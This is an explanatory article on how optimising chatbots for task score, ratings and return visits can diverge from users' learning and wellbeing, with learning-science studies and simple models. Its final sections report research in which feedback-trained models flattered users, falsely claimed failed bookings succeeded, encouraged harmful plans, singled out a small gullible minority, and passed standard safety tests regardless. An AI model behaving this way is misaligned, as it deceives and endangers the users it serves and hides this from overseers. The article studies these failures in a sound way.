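# Conversational AI: task score and engagement versus the user's learning and wellbeing

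## What task score, engagement and benefit measure

A dialogue agent is an AI system that works with a person through conversation, such as a general chatbot, a tutor or a companion app. Nearly all current ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. Developers can train or tune an agent to complete more of its users' tasks, get higher ratings or be used more. These outcomes often go together with leaving the user more able or better off, but they are not the same thing. The difference is easy to see in tutoring, because the point of a tutor is what the student can do later. AI tutors already reach millions of students, according to the research survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026).

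Take a student stuck on 3/4 − 1/6. She types the problem into a chatbot, reads that the answer is 7/12, copies it down and clicks the thumbs-up. The next day she comes back with the rest of the worksheet. Then her teacher writes 5/8 − 1/6 on the board, and she cannot start. (Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran much the same sequence as an experiment with about a thousand adults.)

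Her worksheet is correct, so the *task score* is high. Task score is how well the task gets done while the agent is helping. It is measured by marking the work, for example as the share of problems solved or the share of a program's requirements that a student's tests cover. The thumbs-up is *approval*, a user's or rater's immediate judgement of a reply. Her return visit is *engagement*, how much people use a system, which the company can measure from its logs as time spent, messages sent, visits or renewed subscriptions. The problem on the board measures *unassisted performance*, what she can do afterwards without the agent. Careful researchers also test her beforehand to measure the learning gain, the rise from the first test to the second.

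The story leaves out *wellbeing*, meaning how her life is going. She may be glad of a free evening or dreading the exam. Researchers measure wellbeing by asking people about it, usually with a questionnaire on which they rate their life satisfaction, loneliness or distress.

These measures are harder to separate in practice than in definition. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) collected approval ratings from students whose submitted work had failed and who had just read an AI tutor's feedback on it. The top mark on its five-point scale meant "helpful, all fixed" and the next "helpful, not all fixed", so the ratings partly reflected whether the work was fixed. Students rated only about 38 percent of the sampled submissions, and the paper does not claim that the ratings reflect learning. Approval can also differ from task score. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests* (2026) compared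 general-purpose AI with TestCompass, a tool that recommends what to check in a piece of software and leaves the student to write the checks. Participants found the general AI more helpful, but the share of requirements their work covered did not differ by more than chance could explain.

A cook adjusting a recipe might ask the same fraction question. He wants 7/12 of a cup and has no plans to study arithmetic, so a correct answer is all or nearly all of the benefit to him, and a guiding question would be a nuisance. Returning to the chatbot is not a bad sign in itself, since a student who comes back every evening to practise is engaged and probably learning. These people differ in their *long-term interest*, which is what each would endorse on reflection and over time, and the text of the question may give no clue to it.

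### Where a dialogue agent's behaviour comes from

Companies differ in the details of training and publish only some of them, but they share the same outline. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeatedly adjust a neural network so that it better predicts the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. This stage uses none of the five quantities. The resulting model can continue a page of worked answers as readily as a transcript of a patient tutor.

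Developers then show the model example conversations and train it on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number $r$ such that the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice. In the usual formula,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives replies A and B equal scores, raters can be expected to prefer each half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, they can be expected to prefer it about 88 percent of the time. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the dialogue model writes replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. The reward can come from the reward model, an automatic check (such as whether a sum is right or a program runs), or a second language model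 that grades replies against written guidelines.

System prompts and product metrics can also shape a chatbot's behavior without retraining. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. For example, the developer might instruct the chatbot to offer a hint before an answer. Product metrics shape behavior less directly. A company gives two versions of its chatbot to different groups of users and keeps the version that does better on a chosen metric. If that metric is return visits, engagement shapes the product even though no reply was rewarded for it.

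| Quantity | Where it could enter | When the number is available |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Automatic checks as a reward; standard tests for comparing versions | Within seconds |
| Approval | Raters' choices between replies; users' thumbs-up | Within seconds or minutes |
| Engagement | Product metrics for choosing versions and prompts; possibly a reward | After days or months |
| Unassisted performance | A reward based on a later test, taken by real learners or by simulated students (language models that play learners) | After the help ends, and only if someone sets a test |
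| Wellbeing | Guidelines for raters and grading models; surveys that compare versions | After weeks or longer, and only if users answer |

As the right-hand column shows, task score and approval can be measured cheaply and quickly and are easy to tie to a particular reply. This makes them convenient proxies, measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of what they actually want. The student's failure at the board isn't recorded in the chat log, so an objective that covers only the conversation can't account for it. Adak and colleagues describe how this usually affects tutoring. A model trained to be correct tends to give the full answer, where a good tutor would often hold it back.

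### Practice and lasting learning

The gap between performance and learning is much older than chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on it. The paper defines *performance* as the temporary changes that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, and *learning* as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something later and use it in new settings.

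Learning and better performance can each occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze for ten days made as many errors as rats that never found any. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food all along, so they had already learned the maze. In a 1968 study, people practised following a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding the movement. The guided group did better during training, but six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

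The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork have a theory of why. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020), they separate retrieval strength, how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, how firmly it connects with the rest of what a person knows. Practice adds less to storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. Some forgetting between sessions therefore helps, because the next recall adds more to storage strength. If the theory is right, people should learn little from an answer that is already on the screen. Their earlier paper, *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), argues that learners miss a chance to learn when they look up an answer they could have produced.

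Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow practice down but improve later retention *desirable difficulties*. *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) gives an example. College students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised problems sorted by type, as in most textbooks, and the other practised them shuffled. During practice, the sorted group solved 89 percent and the shuffled group 60 percent. A week later, on new problems, the sorted group solved 20 percent and the shuffled group 63 percent. Students given sorted problems know which formula to use before reading each one, so they don't practise choosing a formula, which the test requires.

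Judging the two methods by practice scores would have led to the wrong choice, and learners' own impressions are not much more reliable. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with identical content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students at the lectures agreed more strongly with statements such as "I enjoyed this lecture" and "Instructor was effective at teaching". A rater choosing between two chatbot replies is in a similar position to those students, but judging a short text is a different task from judging a class, and the physics result does not show how often raters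 are wrong.

Bjork and Bjork stress in their 2020 essay that a difficulty is "desirable" only if the learner has enough background to meet the challenge. A student who has never heard of a common denominator gains little from being left to find one. She needs a worked example, or at least scaffolding, which is partial help, such as hints and questions, that leaves the important step to her.

The *assistance dilemma* is the problem of how much help to give and how much to withhold. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven described it in 2007, drawing on experiments with tutoring software. LearnLab, a learning-science research centre, sets out their view on its page *Assistance dilemma*. Advocates of direct instruction want more assistance and advocates of discovery want less, and Koedinger and Aleven do not expect either side to win the argument. They propose working out the best level of help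 for a given instructional goal and a given state of the student's knowledge. The cook has no instructional goal, so the best level is the whole answer. A dialogue agent faces some version of the problem with every request for help, often without knowing who is asking or what they already know.

### How to read the evidence

A change can raise one of these quantities and lower another. Shuffling the practice problems lowered the score during practice but raised the score a week later. Other changes might raise both, as a better explanation of a misunderstood step plausibly would. Theory alone is not enough to predict which will happen, so the evidence has to come from studies that make one change and measure its effect on at least two of the quantities.

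The strongest common design is the randomised trial. Researchers assign people by chance to a group that gets the treatment or to a control group that does not. With enough people, chance spreads ability, mood and motivation about evenly, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. To compare results across different scales, researchers often report an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

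$$d = \frac{\text{mean of treatment group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores within the groups. By a rough convention, a difference between groups of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The shuffling experiment found very large differences in both phases, with the sorted group ahead by 1.06 standard deviations during practice and the shuffled group ahead by 1.34 on the test.

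*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs after a breakup. It reported a sustained fall in distress, which is a wellbeing outcome. It also asked participants how likely they were to recommend the system, on a scale from 0 to 10. The treatment group averaged 7.92 and the control group 5.80, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, so *d* is 0.92. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group gave a higher rating than about 82 percent of the control group. That is a large effect on approval, but the control group had only filled in a survey, so the figure does not show how the chatbot compares with a friend or a counsellor. It also covers only the people who completed the questionnaire after the session.

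Random assignment doesn't help if a study measures the wrong outcome. *Beyond Average Gains* (2026) randomly assigned learners to a structured visual AI tool or an ordinary text chatbot. Its main outcomes were 50 rating items on topics such as usability, satisfaction and perceived effectiveness. The items drew on a model that psychologists use to predict whether people will keep using a technology. They measure approval and likely engagement, so the trial doesn't show which group learned more.

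The timing of a test can also change which study method looks more effective. Soderstrom and Bjork review a 2006 experiment in which students read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. The rereaders remembered more of the ideas after five minutes (81 percent against 75) but fewer after a week (42 percent against 56).

Many claims about chatbots rest on correlations, and a correlation between use and harm doesn't show which caused the other. If a survey finds that people who talk to a companion app for hours a day are lonelier than people who don't, the app may have reduced their time with friends. Or lonely people may have turned to the app for company, in which case it could even be helping. A divorce or a move to a new city could also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. Correlations can make AI tutors look more effective than they are, since diligent students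 may use them more and would have done well anyway. Liu and colleagues give a similar caution about one of their comparisons, between people who asked the AI for answers and people who asked for hints, because participants chose which kind of help to ask for.

Studies of AI tutors rarely measure whether people learn. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 had at least evidence that the tutor's replies were good teaching, as judged by people or other models. Ten measured learning in real people, and one of those measured delayed retention or transfer to new material. Some of the 88 only set out to build a component, such as a simulated student, and did not need to measure learning. But even among the 62 whose tutors followed an explicit teaching policy, 52 did not measure it.

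## Why an objective that ends with the conversation favours giving answers

Suppose a student brings ten fraction problems to a dialogue agent. Her skill *s*, the chance that she solves a problem of this kind alone, starts at 0.4. For each problem, the agent can give the answer or a hint. If it gives the answer, she always gets the problem right and *s* stays the same. If it gives a hint, she gets the problem right 60 percent of the time, and *s* rises by 0.04 whether or not she succeeds. The numbers are illustrative, but in this example, which response scores better depends on how long the developer keeps measuring her results.

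Ten answers lead to ten solved problems, and ten hints lead to six on average. A developer who rewards the agent for problems solved during the conversation will therefore train it to give answers, even if hints would teach the user far more. If each hint added 0.06 to her chance of solving a problem without help, she would finish the session able to solve every problem of this kind, but the agent would still score ten for giving answers and an average of six for giving hints.

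Now suppose that she has 20 more problems to do alone and the developer counts those too. After ten answers *s* is still 0.4, so she can expect to solve 8 of them, for a total of 18. After ten hints *s* is 0.8, so she can expect to solve 16, for a total of 22. Hints now come out ahead. With *N* later problems, the two totals are equal when

$$10 + 0.4N = 6 + 0.8N$$

which gives *N* = 10. If she has fewer than ten such problems ahead of her, answers are better even on the longer count. The same figure holds for a single hint, because each one costs 0.4 of a solved problem now and gains 0.04 of a problem every time she works alone later. In general, if hints succeed with probability *h* and add *g* to skill, the break-even point is (1 − *h*)/*g* later problems, as long as *s* has not reached 1.

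In reinforcement learning, the standard setting for how much later rewards count is the discount factor γ. A reward n steps later counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, so at γ = 0 only the current reply counts. If the student had an endless run of problems to do alone, a hint would be worth more than an answer once γ passed 10/11, or about 0.91. But a high γ helps only if someone records how she does on the later problems.

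Rewarding engagement doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer rewards return visits, and the student comes back with every later problem she can't solve. Out of 20 later problems, she can expect to return 12 times if the assistant gave her answers and 4 times if it gave her hints, so this reward favours answers too. A longer horizon widens the gap, since the expected returns over 100 problems are 60 and 20. This can happen without anyone intending it, although real training on user feedback involves messier signals than a count of visits.

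### What the result depends on

The engagement result assumes that people return because they are stuck, but learners may also return because they are making progress. If the student instead came back for a harder problem each time she solved one, the same reward would favour hints.

| What the developer counts | After ten answers | After ten hints |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the session | 10 | 6 |
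| Those plus 20 later problems done alone | 18 | 22 |
| Return visits, if she returns with each problem she can't solve | 12 | 4 |
| Return visits, if she returns after each problem she solves | 8 | 16 |

Real users presumably do some of both, and a visit count alone won't show the mix. Some students will also get tired of hints and switch to a chatbot that just gives answers. They will then stop getting hints, and the first chatbot's developer will lose their visits.

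The model also assumes that hints teach, which may not always be true. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people worked out the order of six objects from logical clues, first alone, then in some groups with an AI available, then alone again. On request, the AI revealed the correct position of either one object or three. People who could get one position did no better with the AI than people without it, and somewhat worse afterwards. People who could get three did better while they had the AI and, on average, about as well afterwards. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level, so this is weak evidence against the idea that less help automatically means more learning. Revealing one position gives away part of the solution without teaching a method. If a hint adds only 0.01 to *s*, the break-even point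 moves from 10 later problems to 40, and if it adds nothing, hints never break even.

The assumption that answers leave *s* unchanged could be wrong in either direction. For a beginner who needs a worked example, answers may teach more than hints, which would make them the better choice at every horizon. A user's skill may also fade while the agent does the work. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this second case. In the model, a learner's skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them, and she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does.

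This produces two stable outcomes. She can end up highly skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything, and where she starts decides which. For a learner whose skill equals the AI's skill *a*, the tipping point is a starting share of delegated tasks of

$$\frac{1-a}{1-a+\Delta a}$$

where Δ is how strongly skill decays without practice. With *a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this is one third. If she starts by delegating less than that she ends up skilled, and if she starts with more she ends up dependent. With an AI skill of 0.8 the tipping point falls to one ninth, and a less skilled learner would tip at that share or sooner. So a better AI raises the risk, and it also makes delegation look good for longer. The learner here only ever responds to which method is currently working better. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data and offer it as a guide to the kinds of outcome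 that are possible, so nobody should take one ninth as advice.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

The student in these models wants one thing throughout, but people often have conflicting desires. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

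Their model describes someone scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the person actually wants. After each item there is a probability *p* that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The expected benefit *S* and length *T* of a visit are

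$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the person wanted, and the second covers the scrolling after they'd had enough. If *S* would be negative, they don't visit.

When *W* = 1 and *v* = 3, a feed with *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.8 has an average visit of 5 items and a benefit of 10. A feed with *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.5 also has an average visit of 5 items, but the benefit is 1. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two feeds apart. If it makes the second feed more compulsive, visits get longer until *p* reaches 0.8, and just past that point the user quits altogether. The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it mistakenly assumes that their behaviour directly reveals their preferences.

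In this model, compulsive content is one of two reasons maximising engagement can fail users. The other is content that holds their interest for longer but is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spread a simple explanation over six messages would have the same fault. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best outcome they could get. To find out which case applies, a company can survey people after their visits, or check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people come. It can also insert breaks and see how many people leave at them.

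The chips example carries over to tutoring fairly well. A student who has decided to learn fractions may still take the answer late at night. Her click is good evidence of what she wanted at that moment, but poor evidence of her earlier decision. Other users have no such conflict, such as the cook who needs 7/12 of a cup, or a student who has thought it over and would rather spend the evening on chemistry. A developer therefore can't assume that every request for an answer is an impulse.

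Kleinberg and colleagues model users who have an inner conflict but don't change as a result of what they see, whereas the skill model has a user who changes without any conflict. Either the conflict or the change is enough to make engagement differ from benefit, and a real student can have both problems. Asking her what she wants on reflection would help with the conflict, but less with the skill, because she may not know how much she is learning.

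### Planning beyond the conversation

The obvious remedy for an objective that stops too early is to extend it. Researchers have tried this mostly with decision aids, which are simpler and easier to model than chatbots.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which an algorithm chooses which of three medical tests a doctor will see. The doctor gives far too much weight to the most informative test, so hiding it improves the prediction for the first patient, with an average squared error of 0.0925 against 0.2525 with all three tests. But this doctor understands any test after using it once. Showing all three therefore gives no error after the first patient, while hiding the best test gives the same 0.0925 for every patient. By the third patient, showing all three has the lower total error. Noti and colleagues prove that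 the more weight the algorithm gives to the future, the more informative the tests it should choose. The break-even point comes later for slower learners, as in the fractions example.

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a long horizon with real people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health conditions. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request the recommendation. The researchers collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data instead of experimenting on live users, to work out which help to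 give when. One policy was trained only to get the current question right (γ = 0). Another was trained only to increase correct answers on later questions without AI (γ = 0.99). The second policy optimises skill directly, much as the longer count does for the fractions student.

In both of the experiments that followed, people using the accuracy policy made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, with 316 people, the learning policy beat the accuracy policy on the unassisted test only among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning they are less inclined to do demanding thinking when they don't have to. In the second, with 964 people, it made no significant difference for anyone. The learning policy did not significantly beat always showing the recommendation and explanation in either experiment.

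Buçinca and colleagues point out that the second experiment had fewer practice questions (15 instead of 21), and that the explanations gave facts about exercise without showing how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. This seems plausible. If none of the four available kinds of help teaches much, optimizing for learning over a longer horizon won't change that. Later tutors trained by reinforcement learning can choose from a wider range of replies.

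The AI in Steyvers and Mayer's *When not to help* (2025) also plans over a long horizon and holds back help, but it does so to keep the user willing to follow its advice. In their simulation, the user alternates between familiar situations, where they are always right, and unfamiliar ones, where they are right 30 percent of the time. The AI's advice is always correct, but the user doesn't always follow it. Each time the AI gives advice the user didn't need, the chance that they follow its advice next time falls by 30 percent. The best policy was to stay quiet in familiar situations and advise in unfamiliar ones. It led to 91 percent correct decisions, against 85 percent when the AI always advised and 77 percent when it never did. If the user was right only 70 or 80 percent of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise every time.

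This agent optimises correct decisions by preserving the user's willingness to take advice. Steyvers and Mayer call that willingness "engagement", though it doesn't measure how much someone uses the system. The user's accuracy without advice never changes in the simulation, so improving their skill plays no part. The agent stays silent where the user has nothing left to learn and advises where practice might have taught them something, which is close to the opposite of what a tutor would do. The simulation involved no human participants, but *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) supports the part about attention with an earlier experiment, in which people responded more to an algorithm's advice when they received it less often.

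Approval can also be measured after the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping advisers, with a larger model playing the customer. When the customer rated the adviser at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. One adviser falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and value rose together. This later rating reflects whether the customer got the right television, but it would not show whether they had become any better at choosing one.

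### If the agent is always available

The case for hints depends on the student someday facing these problems alone, and she may not. If she can always ask the agent, all 20 later problems get solved whether it gave her answers or hints in the first session. The totals are then 30 after answers and 26 after hints, and adding more later problems doesn't close the gap, so delegating is the rational choice.

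The essay *No, AI won't deskill students* argues that if an AI is reliably good at a task, people no longer need the skill, as happened with long division. If the AI is not good at the task, people who rely on it will get bad marks, which will push them to learn. The essay allows for two exceptions. Some things are easier to learn early, before students get into the habit of leaving them to AI, and a few people, such as pilots and surgeons, need to keep their skills in case the machine fails.

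This is right for many tasks, including the cook's and most of what people ask a chatbot to do once and never think about again. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) expect people to lose the particular skills they hand over completely. But they think basic abilities such as working memory are probably more resilient, since even deliberate training hardly changes them. Someone who forgets long division, for example, is unlikely to become worse at thinking in general.

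The objection that AI is always available is weaker if it is only usually available. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found growths in about 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients whose colonoscopies were done without the tool. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too, but these doctors had years of practice and the drop came within months. Students also often have to work without AI, since many exams still don't allow it.

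Even an agent that is always available will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails, and that those who lean on AI while learning may never acquire it. The skill model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the agent gets one in ten of the later problems wrong, and the student catches and fixes a wrong answer with probability *s*, she ends up with a correct answer 94 percent of the time if she had answers in the first session, and 98 percent if she had hints. Hints then take 100 later problems to break even, instead of 10. For homework, that is a good argument for delegating. But if each uncaught error did as much harm as ten unsolved problems, hints would again break even at 10, and someone checking drug doses would be well past that point.

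*No, AI won't deskill students* replies that judging work is a different skill from producing it, since an editor can see what is wrong with a novel they could never have written, and that students can practise judging directly. That may well be true, but they would still have to practise. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the task was to judge whether news was real or fake. Talking to an AI helped people while they had it, but they got worse at spotting fake items on their own, and over the weeks they questioned the AI less and agreed with it more. Bad marks only help if somebody notices the errors and the student finds out in time, and *No, AI won't deskill students* concedes that courses often let students pass without this happening.

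*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) offers a more general reply to the objection. In its model, AI is always present, and output depends on a worker's effort, their skill and the AI's help. If skill is fixed and the AI is reliable, more help always increases output, as the objection says. But workers who get more help put in less effort, and in the fuller version of the model, effort builds skill. If skill falls far enough, total output ends up lower than with less AI, even though nobody ever has to work without it. Unreliability can have a similar effect. Workers put in less effort because they expect good output, then fall short when the AI fails, so making an AI more capable without making it fail less often can sometimes reduce what they produce. Whether either effect occurs depends on the task. The paper gives conditions under which each does, but doesn't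 claim that they are typical.

People also need some skills in order to learn other things. A student who never learns to add fractions will have trouble with algebra, and with understanding the agent's explanations of it. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) similarly distinguishes using a pocket calculator, which it considers acceptable, from relying on a language model to write one's first academic essay, which it does not. The fractions example understates the value of these skills because it includes only later problems of the same kind.

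*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that workplaces deliberately give people some tasks that AI could do more efficiently, so that they remain able to judge the results of what they delegate. This accepts a slightly lower task score now in exchange for skill later, and it requires an employer who knows the job well enough to decide which skills are worth the loss.

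## What models learn from ratings and return visits

In the fractions example the developer could choose what to count, but in practice companies mostly count signals from their users, such as a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a visit the next day. People talk to the current model, and some of them rate its replies, stay longer or come back. The developer fits a reward model to those signals and trains the dialogue model against it, which makes high-scoring replies more common. Then people talk to the changed model and the cycle repeats. No one has to find out why a reply scored well, so clear explanations and flattery will both become more common if they raise the signals.

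Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, has described running most of this loop on its own users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels collected automatically from users' behaviour. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the reward model rejected the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made the average conversation up to 70 percent longer and increased retention by more than 30 percent. The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a small model that is long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the company got these gains by selecting among the chatbot's replies, without retraining it.

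Some of the improvement may well have been good for users. Early chatbots often lost track of the conversation, and people presumably stay longer with one that makes sense. But as with Kleinberg and colleagues' two feeds, conversation length and retention don't show whether people stayed because the chatbot was better or because they were using it compulsively.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

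The best-studied side effect of training on approval is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes the response less accurate or the advice worse. Training a model on raters' preferences is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this training increases sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

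Suppose a student writes, "I think 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5." Before this training, the model agrees with her in 20 percent of its replies and corrects her in the other 80 percent. Suppose also that the reward model gives every agreeing reply one point more than every correcting reply. Developers usually balance a higher reward against staying close to the original model. The ideal result of that balance is

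$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of reply *y*, *r* is its reward, β is how hard the training pushes towards reward, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At β = 1, the model agrees with the student 40 percent of the time. At β = 2, it agrees 65 percent of the time. Picking the best of several replies, as Chai did, has a similar effect. With four candidates the student gets an agreeing reply 59 percent of the time, and with sixteen, 97 percent.

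If *p* is the original chance of agreement, the change is

$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting replies. Training therefore increases agreement only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also means that a model which hardly ever agrees with a mistake has little for training to amplify. If the model had started at 1 percent, β = 1 would have taken it only to 2.7 percent. When the push is gentle, the direction depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. When the push is strong, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can reverse it.

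The gap in reward comes from raters' choices between replies. Under the formula that reward models usually use, if raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60 percent of the time, the agreeing reply scores 0.41 points higher. The average gap depends on how strong these preferences are, as well as on which kind of reply wins more often. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine such comparisons, but prefer the correction 99 percent of the time in a tenth, the correction in the tenth scores 4.6 points higher, and the average reward across all ten slightly favours correcting the student.

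Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Balancing the data politically would not remove this bias, because the bias favours whatever the user already believes, and a model can learn to agree with both sides. With a thumbs-up button, users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that this will make sycophancy worse, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer replies that share it.

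To see how often real reward models have this bias, they took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When they then picked the best of *N* replies, sycophancy rose with *N* on those prompts and fell on the rest. So training on preferences teaches models to correct people on many questions and makes them more sycophantic only on a large minority. But these were mostly trivia questions with known answers. The bias could be larger when raters can't look up the answer, such as who was right in a family argument.

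Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the fractions example, a penalty of 1 cancels the gap and brings agreement back to 20 percent. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level. They did not train a model this way, which would require a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. The developer would also have to know which of the users' beliefs are false, which is easy for fractions but hard for most of what people ask advice about.

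### Training directly on users' thumbs

Customers' ratings are free and arrive constantly, so companies have a reason to train models on them instead of paying raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users.

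In each round, the simulated users talked to the current model and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples marked good or bad rather than from comparisons of two replies. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. In each of the four settings, some bad behaviour could earn a good rating.

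| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had worked, suggest not travelling, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it |
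| Political questions | Agreement with their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well apart from some of the advice conversations and a fair amount of agreement with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme, although the researchers did not tell the model to lie or manipulate anyone. Its replies varied at random, the harmful ones got higher ratings, and training made those more common. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

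In these first experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent and gave good ratings to good advice. A minority were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful plans. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage their plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

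This follows from the reward, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98 percent of users and advising everyone well would lose the approval of the other 2 percent. A model therefore scores highest by treating the two groups differently. Any background detail that separated the groups was enough for this to happen, even if it did not mention gullibility.

The researchers tried two mitigations. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely declined. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

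They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful, and most people would be too if they read the conversation without knowing that the booking tool had failed.

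Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training, because the test questions lacked the details that set off the bad behaviour. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before replying did not help much either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

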